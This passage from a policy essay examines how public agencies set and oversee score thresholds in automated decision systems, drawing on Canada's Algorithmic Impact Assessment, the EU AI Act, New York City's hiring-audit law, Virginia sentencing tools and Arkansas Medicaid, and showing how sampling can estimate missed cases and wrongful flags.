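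Several of the policies in Green's survey already required impact assessments, but none required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before launch, or to win public approval. Green's own proposal requires the agency to justify the algorithm and the reviewers' role, but doesn't separately require it to justify the threshold. A council could approve software based on tests at a threshold of 70, and the head of fraud control could lower the threshold to 60 a month later.

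### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. They fill in a questionnaire when they begin designing the system and again before launch, and publish the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains how the answers become an impact level:

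1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about effects on people up to 52, while those about the algorithm carry only 15.
2. It answers 41 questions about how it will reduce the risks, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it earns at least 80 percent of these mitigation points, which in practice means 62, it takes 15 percent off its risk score.
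4. It converts the result into a percentage of 169. Up to 25 percent is Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, up to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Suppose a department has 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points it stays at Level III, but with 62 its score drops to 76.5 risk points, or 45 percent, and it moves to Level II. The assessment therefore has its own threshold, and one point can change what the department must do. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the whole reduction without any consultation points.

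The levels matter because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches different duties to them. These are some of the duties in its 2023 version:

| Level | Outside experts who must review the system | Human role in each decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None required | Nobody specified |
| II | At least one | None required | Nobody specified |
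| III | At least one | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | At least two | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

In the example, the extra mitigation point removes both the human decision and the senior official's approval. Canada therefore uses system-level oversight to decide where individual review is necessary. That decision depends on the accuracy of the score, which the department calculates itself. If officials don't know the answer to a question, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions a department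 could score lower by not knowing about a danger than by reporting it, although some questions have a separate "unsure" option.

Only Level IV comes close to Green's proposal, because ministers outside the department can refuse permission. Even there, the directive doesn't require a public vote or a test of how well people work with the software.

### The questions on the Canadian form

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions in that spring's revision. None of them mentions a threshold. The questions below give officials the best chance to disclose one, but Holt's agency could answer them all truthfully without mentioning its threshold of 70.

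| What an outsider would want to know | Nearest questions | What an agency could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The criteria for evaluating a client's data; the system's output and how to interpret it | The score at which a claim is flagged |
| The alternatives | Whether officials considered a process without automation; why they chose the model; trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's aims | What would have happened at 65 or 75 |
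| The harm from each kind of error | How seriously it could affect people if the system wrongly included or overlooked them | Which of the two errors is worse |
| Who approved it | The senior official responsible for the programme; which organisation configured the system | Who chose 70, and on what evidence |
| Later changes | Whether the department keeps a log of changes to the model and system | The old and new thresholds |

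The question about trade-offs is the most promising. An unusually candid agency would answer that it had accepted more wrongful refusals to catch more fraud. By contrast, officials give the effects of wrongful flags and missed cases a single rating, so a rating of "high impact" does not indicate where the threshold should be.

Departments must also update their assessment when the system's "functionality or scope" changes. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 could flag hundreds more people a month, but a manager could argue that the software still does the same job for the same claimants. The department might then not update the published assessment until its next scheduled review.

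Officials can disclose more than an impact assessment's questions require. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that helps manage employment insurance work, the department explains that staff now give priority to active claims. A claimant's lawyer could challenge this queueing rule. No outside expert had to examine it, because the system scored 30 risk points on an older version of the form, which put it at Level I.

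At the higher levels, expert reviewers could ask about the threshold. They may be reluctant to press the department about it, because each department selects its own reviewers under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes amendments made in June 2025 to strengthen the process by making senior officials more accountable and improving testing and monitoring. An earlier government draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to find and fix problems. A rule like that would connect the review of individual decisions with oversight of the threshold. If reviewers at Holt's agency could tell which flags were wrong, and they overrode most flags between 70 and 75 but few above 90,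 their decisions would be evidence that the threshold was too low.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also contains an assessment duty. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk system, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

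- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they may suffer;
- its arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The threshold isn't on this list. A conscientious agency might include it when describing its process or the risk of wrongful refusals, but another could write that "a trained official reviews all high-risk claims" without defining "high-risk". The item on human oversight could even draw attention away from the threshold, since an agency can complete it by describing reviewers' training and powers.

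The company that builds the system has to disclose more. Annex IV of the Act requires it to document key design choices, including the main classification choices and the reasons for them, which might cover a threshold the vendor recommends. But Holt's agency bought its model and chose the threshold of 70 itself, so the vendor's documents might not contain that number. The vendor keeps these documents for regulators and doesn't have to publish them.

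An organisation must send its Article 27 assessment to a regulator, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval to start using the system. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, though summaries for uses such as policing and migration go in a section closed to the public. Once the system is in use, the organisation must update any outdated information in the assessment. Lowering a threshold would require an update only if the assessment included the old threshold or if the change altered the risks described in it.

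Much depends on the template for the assessment. In a 2025 document, the European Commission listed guidelines containing this template among the guidance it was still preparing. One line requiring a statement of the threshold, the alternatives tested and the name of the person who approved the threshold would fill most of the gap. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so there is time to add this line.

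### New York City's test for hiring software

New York City requires an audit instead. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor compares men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another. If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor uses each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward or receive a given label. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor instead uses what the city's rules call a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get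 an impact ratio.

The median is the middle score, so half the candidates are above it. It has no necessary connection to the threshold at which an employer offers interviews. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a company that has 200 interview places and gives them to the highest scorers. The median test and the company's actual threshold produce very different results:

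| Candidates above the line | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the median) | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 290 | 210 | 0.72 |
| 200 (the company's threshold) | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

This can happen when group A's scores are more spread out, so that group A has more people at both the top and the bottom. The published ratio would be a perfect 1.0, although a candidate from group B would be only 0.43 times as likely to get an interview as one from group A. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination.

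The median test can also raise a false alarm. If 600 people from group A and 400 from group B scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.67, even if each group received 100 interviews. The test is sure to match the company's real selection only when the company interviews half of all applicants, and employers with popular vacancies interview far fewer.

Using the median as a single cutoff is practical because it makes results comparable across employers. One vendor may sell the same tool to hundreds of employers with different thresholds, and the city lets them share an audit under certain conditions. But an auditor who already has everyone's scores could add the ratio at the employer's own threshold with very little extra work, at least where the employer has a fixed one. The auditor could also report the ratio at a few nearby thresholds.

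Even at the right threshold, an audit under Local Law 144 doesn't have to check whether high scorers do the job better, so the results don't show how many good candidates the tool rejects. The required comparisons also leave out age and disability. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a low impact ratio, although the result could help a candidate who sues under an anti-discrimination law.

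### Few employers publish an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Outsiders can't see whether or how a particular employer uses such a tool, so they can't tell whether an employer without an audit is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

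Under these rules, an employer can avoid the audit if recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor among several. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, however, people who were free to choose still followed biased recommendations closely. The same software could therefore produce much the same outcomes in two companies, though only the one that admitted relying on it would need an audit.

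The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144* and found the department's enforcement ineffective. The department had received only two complaints about these tools, and three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

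The word "potential" matters because the auditors were also unsure who was exempt. But the gap between one and 17 suggests that the small number of complaints was a poor measure of compliance. Rejected candidates rarely know that a score was involved, and are even less likely to know that an audit should exist.

### Can an assessment make a bad system look acceptable?

Green's complaint about human reviewers can also apply to assessments and audits. Holt's city council might approve the agency's software because it came with a long report and a moderate impact level, even though nobody had examined the threshold or the back-pay rule.

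In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst says assessments should make developers consider harms early enough to prevent them and leave a record regulators can learn from. He expects companies to weaken the first purpose because they want to avoid liability and protect their profits. Staff would learn to produce documents that satisfy the requirement without affecting the project. But he supports assessments, partly because even imperfect records could teach regulators how companies make design choices. Regulators lose that benefit for thresholds if companies don't have to record them.

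Jacob Metcalf and colleagues make a different objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that assessors construct an "impact" to stand in for the harm people suffer, and that the two can differ. Whoever defines the impact therefore influences what an organisation has to answer for. In New York's audit, for example, the harm to a candidate is losing an interview, but the measured impact is scoring below the median. A company can honestly report good results on this measure while the harm continues.

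Neither work measures how often assessments mislead people. Like individual review, an assessment is most dangerous when it leads a council to approve software it would otherwise have rejected.

Supporters of assessments can answer that they should be made harder to fake, starting with access for outsiders. The ACLU was able to test alternatives to Allegheny's design because the county gave it records and model weights. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary software and to let outside auditors do so. Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents created under the Act and, if these aren't enough, request a technical test. But access alone won't solve the problem. New York's auditors already have the scores, and the rules still direct them to the median.

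Publishing assessments can help people outside the organisation. A Canadian immigration lawyer reads them to learn how software may affect his clients' cases, according to an article republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But publication can discourage honesty, since an employer that posts a bad ratio risks a lawsuit. New York could reduce the temptation to claim an exemption from its audit rule by requiring all employers that score candidates to state publicly why they think the rule doesn't apply to them.

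Agencies have a stronger reason to keep some thresholds secret. If Holt's agency announced that it flags claims at 70, a dishonest claimant who knew enough about the model might adjust an answer to score 69. That could justify keeping the exact number out of the public report, but not withholding it from an auditor or the body that approves the system. The agency could still publish how many people it flags and how many of those flags turn out to be wrong.

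An assessor's findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. Cambridge's council can reject a surveillance proposal and Canada's Treasury Board can refuse to approve a Level IV system, but an auditor under Local Law 144 can only report a ratio.

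The power to refuse a system at launch would not have stopped the immigration service from removing the release option from its risk tool years later. To prevent such a change, an approval would have to list the settings it covers, including the threshold and the default, and lapse if managers altered them. Freezing every setting would cause delays, since Holt's agency would need permission even to repair the back-pay code. The council could instead approve a range, such as 68 to 75, and let the agency correct proven errors immediately. Managers could then raise the threshold to 75 during a staff shortage, but they would have to go back to the council before lowering it to 60.

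## Who should choose a threshold, and how can the public take part?

Suppose managers at Dana Holt's agency ask the city council for permission to lower the threshold to 60. The agency's analysts can estimate what would happen to claimants at 60, but they can't settle whether the result would be worth having. Governments and charities have made that kind of judgment by writing it into a statute, putting it through public rulemaking, letting affected people help design the formula, or asking an advisory body. These methods differ greatly in how much participants could change.

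### What experts can and can't settle

With reliable records, analysts can count the wrongful flags and missed cases at each threshold, check whether the figures differ between groups, and estimate how uncertain those figures are. Choosing a threshold also requires deciding how many wrongful flags are as bad as one missed case, and the cost rule depends on that ratio. Statisticians have no more right to choose it than claimants or taxpayers do.

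Few people could say whether a missed case is three or six times as bad as a wrongful flag. It is easier to choose between concrete results. The analysts might offer the council these invented monthly figures:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Wrongful flags | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 540 | 180 | 340 |
| 70 | 800 | 320 | 220 |
| 60 | 1,400 | 800 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 70 catches another 120 wrong claims and adds 140 wrongful flags, slightly more than one for each wrong claim caught. Lowering it from 70 to 60 also catches another 120 but adds 480 wrongful flags, or four for each. A councillor could accept the first change and reject the second without naming an acceptable ratio of wrongful flags to wrong claims caught.

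Facts and values aren't perfectly separate. Someone had to define a "wrong" claim before the analysts could count any, and might have treated an honest mistake of a few dollars the same as a hidden job. People outside the agency also know facts that its analysts don't. A bakery worker could have told them that employers sometimes pay overdue wages in one sum.

### Legislation: Virginia's 25 percent

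In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Virginia Code's *§ 17.1-803. Powers and duties* (2014) required a new sentencing commission to determine, "with due regard for public safety needs", whether it was feasible to place 25 percent of eligible offenders in alternatives such as probation, fines or electronic monitoring. If it was, the commission had to build that goal into the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines.

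The legislators had chosen a volume, much as an agency does when it sets its threshold by capacity. They didn't say how high a person's risk of reoffending had to be before prison became the right sentence.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission turned the goal into a score. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and gave points for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years, including age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. It then set the threshold so that the 25 percent with the lowest scores would get a recommendation for an alternative. The commission's slides (2008) report that 12 percent of those below the threshold reoffended, compared with 38 percent of those above it. These estimates come from a study finished in 2001, seven years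 after the legislators settled on 25 percent.

Virginia introduced the tool statewide in July 2002. If a defendant scored 35 or less, a ticked box on the cover sheet showed the judge that the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. The judge could still impose the usual term without giving written reasons, because either sentence counted as following the guidelines. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a supervisor must give written reasons for overriding the high-risk default.

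The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2004 Annual Report* (2004) shows what judges did in 6,141 eligible cases in the year to June 2004:

| | Judge gave an alternative | Judge gave the usual jail or prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended an alternative | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| Tool did not | 17.6% | 44.9% |

Judges rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations. They still gave alternatives to 34 percent of these offenders, exceeding the legislators' goal, but just over half of the people who received one had scored too high for the tool to recommend it. An alternative could also be a shorter jail or prison term than the guidelines would otherwise have advised. Nearly half of the people who were recommended for an alternative and received one were still incarcerated.

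The share of eligible cases in which the tool recommended an alternative had also drifted from 25 percent. The commission had set the threshold using offenders from 1996, and by 2004 the share was 38 percent, although missing forms may account for some of the difference. In the Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2004), legislators nevertheless told the commission to study whether the tool could recommend alternatives for more low-risk offenders. In July 2004 the threshold rose from 35 to 38 points. Judges had already been diverting some people who scored 36 to 38, who made up one in five of those diverted without a recommendation.

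The tool did influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared otherwise similar defendants just on either side of the threshold. Those who narrowly qualified for a recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. However, people with high scores got longer sentences than before, so total incarceration didn't fall. The researchers also found no robust evidence of less reoffending.

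Part of the explanation is that judges were pursuing an aim the statute had left out. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to be lenient with many young defendants despite their scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Legislators could have debated this trade-off openly if someone had presented it to them in 1994.

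Two tools have since replaced the original, one for drug offences and one for larceny and fraud. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, they recommended alternatives in 49 percent of 4,225 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and judges followed 49.3 percent of those recommendations. About 24 percent of eligible offenders therefore had a recommendation and received an alternative. That is close to the original goal, but it required recommending alternatives for about twice that share of offenders.

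Virginia's voters could replace the legislators, who could change the volume. The legislators had much less control over who went to prison, because they left the default and the final decision to judges.

### Rulemaking: home care in Arkansas

Legislators never discuss most thresholds, so agencies choose them. A dispute in Arkansas shows how much people can achieve through an agency's duty to consult the public on a proposed rule.

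Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which provides public health coverage for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, and the group determined their hours. Kevin De Liban, a legal-aid lawyer, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that most people dropped from about eight hours of care a day to about five. Seven recipients sued, alleging an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours.

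In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change. He barred it from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule properly. But the department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative council approved it later that week, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

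The emergency rule used the same method. Griffen blocked it and held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court found that the department had used the emergency procedure lawfully, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then a new permanent rule had been in force since October 2018 and Griffen had lifted his ban. The justices dismissed the department's other appeal in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was nothing left to decide.

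The plaintiffs had wanted nurses to make the decisions again. A federal Medicaid official ruled that out, writing in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the federal agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." The state later proposed replacing the algorithm with an estimate of the minutes each person needed for tasks such as dressing and bathing. The newspaper reported that this proposal was part of a plan to slow the growth of Medicaid spending by $835 million by 2021, a goal the governor had set in 2015.

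The lawsuit protected people's care for a time and forced the department to defend its method in public, but it couldn't guarantee anyone eight hours of care. A court enforcing a duty to consult checks whether the agency gave notice and considered the replies, and an agency that did both can usually keep its formula. The people commenting in Arkansas were also arguing about how to divide a budget that others had already limited.

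### When software works as an unpublished rule

The public can't comment through rulemaking if an agency makes its choice in software and never announces a rule. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that some mandatory software should have to go through public rulemaking too. His main example is the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which examiners must use when they first decide a claim for US disability benefits. It leads them through screens and produces the official explanation of the decision. If the software makes a lawful line of reasoning hard to use, that reasoning won't appear in the explanation, and a judge who later reads the explanation can't tell that anything is missing.

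The Social Security Administration once updated the tool to stop examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on a particular rule about claimants' medical condition and work background. Talbert treats this as changing how the legal standard worked without amending the regulation. But the agency's wording suggests that it was preventing a mistake, and if so, the public lost little by not being consulted. His comparison with the immigration service is stronger, because the service removed a lawful recommendation, "release", from its risk tool. He cites an estimate that this halved releases.

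Talbert would apply his argument only where three conditions hold:

- officials must use the software in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
- its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases;
- its output becomes part of the record that courts review.

Talbert expressly excludes threshold adjustments that neither change the available reasoning nor materially affect outcomes, so moving Holt's threshold from 70 to 71 would presumably need no consultation. Moving it to 60 would have a material effect, but an agency could reply that its reviewers can still reason as before. The condition about reasoning therefore makes the test a poor fit for thresholds, which can change thousands of outcomes without restricting what a reviewer may think. Talbert's article is a proposal, and agencies can also argue that such tools only organise their internal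 procedure, which federal law exempts from consultation.

### Designing the formula together

Helping to write a proposal is different from commenting on a finished one. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how American transplant doctors, patients and officials spent about ten years rewriting the formula that decides who is offered a donated kidney. Far more people need kidneys than can get them, and many die waiting.

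An early proposal gave great weight to the extra years of life a kidney transplant would bring. It would have gained the most years in total but moved many older patients down the list. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings and in written comments. A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age, and federal civil-rights officials warned that this could be unlawful age discrimination.

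The formula that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The best 20 percent of kidneys go first to the 20 percent of adults expected to live longest after a transplant, while waiting time counts for much more for the rest of the kidneys. Waiting time now runs from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital listed the patient years later. This helped Black patients in particular, because hospitals had often listed them late.

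Analysts simulated the proposals, so everyone could see roughly who would gain and who would lose. No simulation could show whether 20 percent was fairer than 10 or 30, so the participants had to argue about that, and their arguments changed the formula.

They didn't cover everything that affected the queue. Patients not yet on dialysis could start earning waiting time only when their estimated kidney function fell below a threshold. Common methods of estimating it adjusted the result upward for Black patients, who therefore crossed the threshold later. The national transplant network didn't prohibit those methods for this purpose until 2022.

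Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested a faster approach in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped to build a formula for choosing who gets each donation:

1. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. Software fitted a model to these choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule of their own, and they picked whichever version represented them better.
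2. When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients.
3. The models voted by Borda count, in which a recipient earns more points the higher a model ranks it. The charity's staff saw the recipients with the most points as recommendations.

The voting method can change which option wins. Suppose three models rank recipients in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. First place earns two points and second place earns one. A gets six points and B gets seven, so B wins even though a majority put A first. This scoring method favours an option that most people find acceptable over one that a narrow majority ranks first and everyone else ranks last.

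Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs. In tests on past donations, the joint formula sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, without losing efficiency. Participants could thus change the order of the whole queue, which the Arkansas plaintiffs never did. But this was a small group at one charity, and organisations spoke for the people who would eat the food. The method also suits gifts better than entitlements, because a vote couldn't decide whether Holt qualifies for her supplement, though it could help her agency choose between 70 and 75.

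### Advisory bodies: Amsterdam and a mapping exercise

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications to help decide which ones to investigate. When the system was nearly finished, the city asked for advice from its Participation Council, which includes people on benefits and their advocates. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, reports that the council objected to the project and the city went on to a pilot anyway.

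Tests had more effect. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In the 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city then dropped it. The council had questioned whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all, and good test results wouldn't have settled that question.

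An advisory body can also find gaps in what an agency has published. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied an unnamed Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on its entry for Avola, a tool that applies the welfare rules and advises caseworkers on eligibility. The eight participants were four city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil-society organisations. Six of them joined three-hour workshops, where they marked up a printed map of the system and the bodies that control it.

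The participants added much that the register had left out. City staff explained which politicians commission and approve the tool. The civil-society participants added ways to complain outside the city government and asked who had carried out the risk assessments, and when. Someone from the ombudsman's office warned about out-of-date records. The researchers used these contributions to trace how a person could wrongly lose benefits, for example if a caseworker trusted a result based on old data.

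The register showed that the city had assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights, but not what it had found. The researchers obtained the assessment, in which the city had answered a question about error measures by saying that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a number, nobody can have an informed argument about which errors to accept.

Nobody in the study could change Avola, its rules or even the register. No welfare claimants took part, because the researchers had chosen people who represent or advise them. The ombudsman's staff found the map remote from their work, and one pointed out that the only human connection it showed was the meeting between citizen and caseworker.

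### Objections to public participation

Sherry Arnstein, an American planner, complained in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that officials often consult people without giving them any power over the result. Mona Sloane and colleagues extended the complaint to software in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning of "participation-washing". Amsterdam's pilot lends some support to their warning, because the city could truthfully say it had consulted benefit recipients. An agency can reduce the danger by stating beforehand which settings are still open and who will decide, and by explaining afterwards why it rejected any advice. Holt's council could go further and let a panel of claimants send a proposed threshold back for a second vote. Green's proposal for public approval would make the whole system wait for a decision like this.

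Giving the public real power creates a different problem, because most voters will never be flagged. Suppose that lowering Holt's threshold to 60 saved each household in the city a dollar a month. A majority might vote for it, even though nearly all the harm would fall on the 480 additional people wrongly flagged every month. Letting only claimants vote would favor a higher threshold, because missed cases mostly harm other people, including, in child protection, children who can't attend a meeting.

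A Borda count gives some protection to minorities who rank an option last, but too few of them may take part to affect the total. Legal limits protect them more reliably. In the kidney debate, age-discrimination law restricted what the committee could adopt, however popular a proposal might have been. A council could likewise cap the share of qualified claimants the agency may wrongly flag, both overall and in each large group, and let the public choose only among thresholds that stay within that cap.

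Debating a threshold in public may also help people cheat, though how much depends on what goes into the score. Virginia's threshold of 38 was public, and defendants can't change their age or criminal record to get under it. The kidney formula estimates survival from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants, which are also hard to fake. If Holt's agency had to keep its threshold secret to prevent cheating, the council could still debate the invented table of errors with the scores removed.

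Time to take part is harder to provide. Patients could influence the kidney formula partly because the process lasted a decade, but many people on dialysis spend several hours at a clinic three times a week. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that broad participation uses so many resources that it can create injustices. People with spare time and confidence will have more say. He would rather make existing public institutions more democratic than ask more people to take part in more decisions about AI.

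Virginia's experience partly supports him, since its legislature set a goal and later revisited it without asking every citizen to study risk scores. But those legislators never had to consider the trade-off between reoffending and imprisonment, or the effect on young defendants. An ordinary vote in Holt's council could likewise miss the back-pay problem. A small panel that includes claimants, chosen partly by lot and paid for its time, could examine the analysts' options before the councillors vote. It would need to meet only when a change required the council's approval.

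## How can an agency find out that a threshold is wrong?

Before Dana Holt's council can choose between 60 and 70, its analysts need to know how past claims turned out. The agency's ordinary records contain its decisions but very little about whether they were right. The agency can get better evidence by checking random samples of claims and retesting the software at intervals. US federal prisons have tried retesting under a law that requires it every year.

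### What ordinary records leave out

At the lower threshold in the 10,000-case example, the software flagged 1,000 claims, of which 350 were wrong. Reviewers cleared 144 and refused 856, including 520 that were correct. If a manager treats every refusal as a wrong claim, she will conclude that 86 percent of the flags were right, when the true figure is 35 percent. If a tenth of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, her figure falls only to 80 percent, and the records still show the other 468 as having claimed money they weren't owed.

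She will also see almost no missed cases, because the 150 wrong claims among the 9,000 unopened files count as correct. On these figures, a low threshold seems to do almost no harm.

Training the software on the same records can also make it worse. If Holt's vendor built its next model from refusals like these 856, the model would flag more claims like the 520 that were in order. Holt's own claim would be among the mislabelled examples unless somebody told the vendor what the tribunal decided.

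### How a threshold goes wrong by itself

A threshold can also become wrong without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. If a large employer in Holt's city switches from monthly to weekly pay, its workers will get five payments in some months and four in others. The contractor's code treats any month's pay as typical, so these workers will appear to earn 25 percent more in a five-payment month than in a four-payment month. Some of them will cross the threshold of 70, though they are no more likely to have made a mistake than before.

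Practices also change over time. If managers cut the review time for each file from 20 minutes to 10, reviewers may clear fewer wrongful flags. Each flag then does more harm on average, and the old threshold is too low even if the scores are just as accurate.

Whether anyone notices depends partly on how the agency set the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 70, the switch to weekly pay might raise the number of flags from 800 to 1,000 a month, which a manager would see. An agency that always flags the 600 highest scores would still have 600 flags, because the weekly-paid workers would displace other people from the queue.

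### Estimating missed cases from a sample

The agency in the 10,000-case example could pick 900 of its 9,000 unflagged files at random and have experienced staff investigate each one fully. On average, 15 of the 900 will be wrong. Each sampled file represents ten, so the agency would estimate that 150 of the 9,000 are wrong.

Another sample might contain 10 wrong claims or 20. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. If N is the number of unflagged files, n the number sampled and p the share of the sample that is wrong, the standard error of the total is

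N × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

With 15 wrong claims in the sample, p is 15/900, or 0.0167, which gives

9,000 × √[ 0.0167 × 0.9833/900 × 8,100/8,999 ] ≈ 36

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 71 cases, on either side of the estimate, so the range for the total is roughly 80 to 220. If the agency drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true total. The formula is only approximate with so few wrong claims in the sample, and an exact method puts both ends of the range slightly higher.

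That range is wide, and halving it would take nearly 2,800 files, but it is enough to show that the manager's figure of almost no missed cases is badly wrong. If the 10,000 cases are a year's work, staff would need to check 75 unflagged files a month. These claimants have done nothing to prompt a check, so the agency should pay them while it investigates.

To judge a threshold under the cost rule, the agency needs to know what share of the claims close to it are wrong. The total number missed isn't enough, since every practical threshold misses some. Suppose the agency uses the higher threshold and samples 100 of the 500 claims that only the lower one would have flagged. It should find about 20 wrong claims, which would put the share among all 500 between 13 and 27 percent. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a wrongful flag, the agency should flag any claim with more than a 9 percent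 chance of being wrong, so the threshold is too high. If a missed case is only twice as bad, the cutoff is 33 percent and the agency should leave these claims unflagged. If it is four times as bad, the cutoff is 20 percent, which is within the sample's range, so the agency can't tell from this sample whether to flag them.

The agency learns more about the threshold from these 100 files than from 900 spread over every score. It still needs some checks at lower scores, because a model can be badly wrong about a whole type of claimant. In Holt's city, the man who hid a second job scored only 55.

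### Checking flags, overrides and appeals

Wrongful flags are much more common than missed cases, so a smaller sample is enough. If staff fully investigated 100 of the 1,000 flagged claims, they would find about 65 in order, and could estimate that the true share is between 56 and 74 percent. The sample has to include claims that nobody opened. At Holt's agency, 200 flagged claims lapse each month, and comparing them with the reviewed claims closest to them in score would give some idea of whether the reviewers help.

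The checker shouldn't see the score or the first decision, and needs better evidence than the reviewer had. A checker who saw the same screen as Holt's reviewer would see that her declared income was below her recorded income and mark the refusal correct.

Overrides and appeals are poor measures of the error rate, because reviewers make mistakes and many people never appeal. They are more useful for finding causes. If the tribunal reverses three refusals because of back pay, an analyst can search the payroll register for every claimant with an unusually large payment in one month and count how many people the fault affected, including those who never appealed.

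### Sampling under the Digital Services Act

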